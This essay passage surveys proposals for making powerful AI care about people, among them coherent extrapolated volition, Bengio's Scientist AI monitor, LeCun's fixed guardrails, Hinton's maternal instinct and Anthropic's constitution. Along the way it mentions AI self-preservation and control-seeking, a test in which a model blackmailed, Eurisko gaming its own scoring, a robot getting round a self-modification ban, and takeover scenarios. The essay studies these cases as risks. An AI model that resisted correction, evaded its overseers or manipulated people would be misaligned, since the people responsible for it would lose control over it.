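Three years later, the emphasis had changed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that building a friendly AI was harder than wiping out humanity, which would take only a self-improving system whose makers didn't understand its goal. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He now preferred a less personal name for what he wanted to build, saying it would be more accurate to call it a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization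 Process".

In the draft of a chapter published in 2008 as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) urged readers not to look for reasons why a powerful AI would be friendly whatever its design. He compared this to the mistake of many biologists before the 1960s, who expected natural selection to produce nice results, thought up reasons why it would, and were disappointed. Caplan (2016), an economist who doubts many of Yudkowsky's predictions, agreed in a reply to him that AIs are not "automatically nice".

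In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares went much further. Soares told Persuasion that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely result is that everybody dies. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that the AI wouldn't care about people and would kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own ends. Huntington's review for family doctors, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), describes the future the book predicts as the total replacement of human ideals.

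In both 2001 and 2025, Yudkowsky expected a machine that bore people no ill will, but by 2025 he had lost confidence that its makers could make it care about them. In 2001 he had assumed that programmers would design an AI's goals, whereas the 2025 book is about trained systems. The book's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that training can't reliably produce care for people, and the absence of human instincts doesn't establish that claim.

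The interviewer on Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give us hope. Soares answered with the book's comparison between training and human evolution. Byrnes and Pope had already pointed out weaknesses in that comparison. Current systems provide some evidence for each side. Training on stories about admirable AIs made Claude behave better in situations unlike those in the stories, but it didn't end the blackmail.

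Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has argued that a machine with even slight kindness towards people might spare them, because it would sacrifice so little. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a machine with the rest of the solar system at its disposal would lose very little by leaving us ours. In 2024 Yudkowsky compared this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which he can easily afford but won't necessarily hand over. The small size of the sacrifice doesn't give the machine a reason to spare us, but it does mean that a weak reason could be enough, provided that the machine cares about people in roughly the right way.

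### Copying part of a person

Human selfishness has limits. Someone who wants the biggest slice of cake may also be embarrassed to take it, want the other guests to like him, and feel full after two slices. A machine that wanted only its own benefit would have none of these limits, which is why Yudkowsky compared it to a bacterium. He doubted that even the best evolutionary psychologists understood human selfishness well enough to copy it with its limits intact.

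An AI built without human drives might also lack kindness. In 2004 Yudkowsky estimated that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. If programmers copied the ten that seemed most important, the copies would be slightly wrong, but he thought everything they left out would cause more trouble. His example was *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots protect people from all harm and leave them no liberty.

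Suppose an old man in a care home wants to walk in the garden, and the walk is worth 5 to him. He has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling, which would be as bad as losing 500, so the risk reduces the walk's expected value by 0.5.

| What the carer values | Value of the walk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| His safety and his enjoyment | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | He goes out |
| His safety, and his enjoyment at half its true weight | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 | He goes out |
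| His safety only | −0.5 | He stays in |

The carer in the second row badly misjudges how much he enjoys the garden but still makes the right choice. The carer in the last row cares about him but will keep him indoors for the rest of his life. An inaccurate copy of a value can do less harm than a missing one, unless it is too inaccurate. If a carer gave his enjoyment a tenth of its true weight, it would only just balance the risk.

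Care without its usual human limits is dangerous in a different way from unlimited selfishness. Human carers get tired, feel rude when they interfere, and have other people to look after. Most also want the people they care for to make some of their own decisions. A machine that cared about people but had none of these restraints would have no reason to leave them alone.

Some writers fear that an almost friendly machine could be worse than an indifferent one. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* describes an AI that truly loves mankind but decides, through reasoning too long for anyone to check, to put it down like an old, sick dog, using a virus that keeps people intensely happy until they die. In a discussion of MIRI's strategy published by Open Philanthropy (2013), one participant asked how many designs worse than a paperclip maximiser lie close to the friendly ones. Yudkowsky thought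 in 2004 that careless builders would seldom get close enough to a friendly design for this to matter, because most of them would kill everyone. Training on human writing may have made near misses more likely than he expected, since a language model picks up many human concerns at once, in unknown proportions.

Yudkowsky's own solution, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, was to avoid writing a list. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed. It wouldn't copy every human drive. In one of his examples, Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If Fred could reduce his hatred, he would be horrified at what he had planned, so the AI should disregard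 his wish to kill Steve. Yudkowsky distinguished what is "human" in us from what is "humane", meaning what we, as humans, wish we were.

But people don't always wish to be gentler. A soldier might want to feel less pity for the enemy, and a strict father might regret being soft. Yudkowsky said he thought his method would favor the good in human nature, but he wasn't sure. Nobody knows how to carry out the calculation either, so people who want a safe machine sooner have proposed designs that need less of it, ranging from a machine with no motives to a copy of an entire person.

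### Leaving the motives out

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building Scientist AI, a system that doesn't want anything. One part would suggest theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would try to explain what people write instead of imitating them. If a thousand people wrote that a herb cures colds, it would have to explain why they wrote it, and one possible reason among others is that the herb works.

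Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system to check other AIs. Before an AI agent carried out a plan, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the plan if that chance was too high. It would have no wish to survive, no pride in its work and no kindness. The people who used it would have to supply the kindness by asking the right questions and deciding what counts as harm.

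Bengio and colleagues recognise that someone could turn this system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. A company whose rivals sell agents would have a strong reason to do this. It is also unclear how far a system without goals could get in science, where researchers constantly have to decide which questions are worth pursuing.

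### A few fixed drives

LeCun would give machines a few drives that they can't change. In a design he published in 2022, the machine predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses the action that scores best. Engineers write part of the scoring rule and fix it permanently. In 2025 he said that the two main guardrails should be submission to humans and empathy, along with many simpler ones such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to animal instincts.

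A robot that only submits will carry out cruel orders as readily as kind ones, so much depends on empathy. If a landlord tells the robot to evict a sick tenant, the engineers must already have decided how much the tenant's distress counts against an order and how to measure it. If the robot looks for frowns, it may learn to prevent frowns, which is the same problem as the smiley faces. LeCun expects engineers to find and correct such mistakes as they go, as he did in the argument about the coffee robot.

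Waser also wanted fixed drives, but he proposed moral emotions such as guilt and shame. He argued that people restrain themselves because of these feelings rather than good reasoning, since they often use clever reasoning to make excuses. He therefore thought a machine should have emotions that it can't edit and that can overrule its calculations. One of his unbreakable rules is that no machine should want to have no equals.

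His evidence that editing is dangerous came from Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by how useful they were. One new rule got almost the highest possible score. The program's author, Douglas Lenat, found that after other rules made valuable discoveries, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat eventually protected a small part of the code from the rest of the program. Another new rule called for deleting all machine-made rules because they were terrible, and Eurisko happened to choose that rule as one of the first to delete.

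Waser would score an action by how it affects other individuals' ability to survive, improve themselves, gain resources, reproduce and live in a community. This avoids listing everything people value, but it can give the wrong result for some people. A monk who gives up property and children does worse on at least two of these measures, even though he is living as he chooses. Waser presented the scheme as a sketch and intended to add values such as diversity and justice later.

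He also accused Yudkowsky of caring only about humans, and wanted a morality that made no distinction between people and machines. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that description. In "Why don't you care about the values of any entities", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they would hate to see humanity create thinking, feeling machines and enslave them. They don't consider the issue important for the book's main argument, because people's willingness to love a machine doesn't make the machine love them.

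### Borrowing an instinct

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, when he said developers should give AI something like a maternal instinct. He expects intelligent agents to acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, Futurism's *Mommy Issues* reports. He therefore thinks that keeping them submissive won't work. His model was a baby controlling its mother, the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He thought an AI with such an instinct would be more likely to protect people, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025). Entrepreneur reports that he admitted he didn't know how to build it.

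At the same conference, Hinton warned that a superintelligent AI could manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). His warning and his remedy both compare AI to an adult with a small child, but only in the remedy does the adult care about the child.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who also spoke there, disagreed with Hinton and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton's comparison with a mother and baby leaves out that agency. A mother feeds her crying baby because she already wants it to be well, but the baby doesn't choose where the family lives. Good parents also prepare their children to manage without them, and an AI that copied only their protectiveness might treat adults as infants for ever. LeCun described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own. If so, it raises the same question about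 how to define empathy.

Real mothers are also less devoted to each child than the comparison suggests. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented how often human mothers in hard circumstances have neglected or abandoned infants. Even in good times, a mother and child can want different things. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours her taking food from one child to feed another whenever the second gains more than the first loses. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a child is only half as related to a full sibling as to itself. Selection therefore favours the first child resisting unless the sibling gains more than twice what the first child loses. A maternal AI would also have to choose between people, and a mother's instinct is a poor guide to fairness between her own children and other people's.

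Hinton hoped that others would work out the engineering. Byrnes, the physicist who compared training to a person's lifetime of learning, has been trying to find out how such instincts operate in the brain. He thinks most of the brain learns from experience, while a smaller part, including the hypothalamus, supplies inborn drives as rewards. If researchers could discover how that part produces compassion, they could write similar rewards for a machine that learns as brains do.

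Genes can't contain the thought "my friend Sara is sad", because the brain's plan is fixed years before a person meets Sara. Yet some inborn circuit must recognise, among everything a person has learned, the thoughts about someone else's feelings. Byrnes has sketched how this might happen, starting from simple signals such as faces and voices, but nobody has shown that the sketch is right.

If engineers could build human drives into a machine, they could try to include compassion and leave out envy and the desire for rank. The mouse experiments are slightly encouraging, because the mice still mated after researchers silenced an attack circuit. But compassion may depend on less attractive drives. Someone who doesn't care what others think of him may boast less, but he may also feel less ashamed when he hurts them. Human history shows that even a full set of human instincts doesn't guarantee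 kindness. A machine would also have a different body and upbringing, and perhaps far more power than any person has had.

### Borrowing a whole character, or a whole brain

Anthropic tries to give its language model, Claude, many human concerns at once by training it to be a particular character. In January 2026 it published a long constitution that describes this character and explains why Anthropic chose it. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions but relies mostly on Claude's judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people it deals with and about the world. For now, Anthropic also asks it to prioritise not undermining human oversight above its other ethical values, in case training has given it bad values without anyone noticing.

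The constitution gives reasons against training an AI to have no values of its own and only follow instructions. One is that such an AI would have nothing to fall back on if it stopped obeying. Another is that people have long experience of human-like minds and almost none of other kinds, so it may be unwise to go further from the human dot on Yudkowsky's map than necessary. Waser made a similar argument for designing a human-like self. Bengio takes almost the opposite view, because he thinks imitating people may be how machines learn to protect themselves and deceive.

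Anthropic's approach has the advantage that people can already test it. But a model might learn to describe good values without acting on them when something is at stake. Anthropic also sells the model whose values it writes, so it may find it hard to notice where helping customers conflicts with kindness to everyone else.

The most complete method would be to copy the brain of a kind person. Nothing would be missing at the start, and nobody would have to list her values or understand how compassion works. Yudkowsky agreed that a nice human starts with the moral complexity that makes a decision friendly, but he doubted that anyone could scan a brain and safely improve it before someone built an AI from scratch. He compared the plan to building an airliner by enlarging a bird. He also feared that a brain pushed beyond its natural limits would go mad.

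Her circumstances would change even if her brain didn't. If the copy ran 1,000 times as fast as the original, she would wait about 2.7 years for a reply that her sister sent the next day. Anyone would find it hard to stay close to people under those conditions. The copy would also have a human temper and interest in rank, along with powers no human has had. If she began to edit herself, she would become a partial copy. She might first remove the need for sleep, then boredom, and later the shame that interrupted her work.

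### Would the machine keep its kindness?

Hinton predicted that most superintelligent AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. Yudkowsky's seed AI would protect its goals in the same way, and he wrote that he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder.

This reasoning protects final goals better than it protects feelings. A mother would refuse a pill that stopped her loving her baby, but she might accept one that made his crying at night less unpleasant. If the distress was what got her out of bed to feed him, he could then go hungry. The guilt Waser proposed for machines has the same weakness. A machine that wants profit and feels guilty about lying has a reason to get rid of the guilt, which is why he wanted to make the guilt impossible for the machine to change. But Omohundro's robot got around a ban on changing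 its own code by building a second machine. Guilt is safer in a machine that already cares about the people it might deceive, because the guilt then helps the machine do what it wants.

A machine could also lose its kindness by accident. Suppose it redesigns itself 1,000 times, and each redesign has a 0.1% chance of spoiling its concern for people. The chance that this concern survives is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the machine catches and repairs 99% of the mistakes, the chance rises to about 99%. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could check its changes by mathematical proof, as engineers do for chips with 155 million transistors. But a proof needs an exact statement of what must stay the same, and nobody has one for kindness that a network learned from examples.

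It is good for a machine to keep a drive only if the drive was the right one. A machine that protects its concern for people will protect a distorted concern just as firmly, like the carer who keeps the old man indoors. Hinton has since said that we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". But if an AI mother turned out to value only safety, the people in its care would want to be able to correct it.
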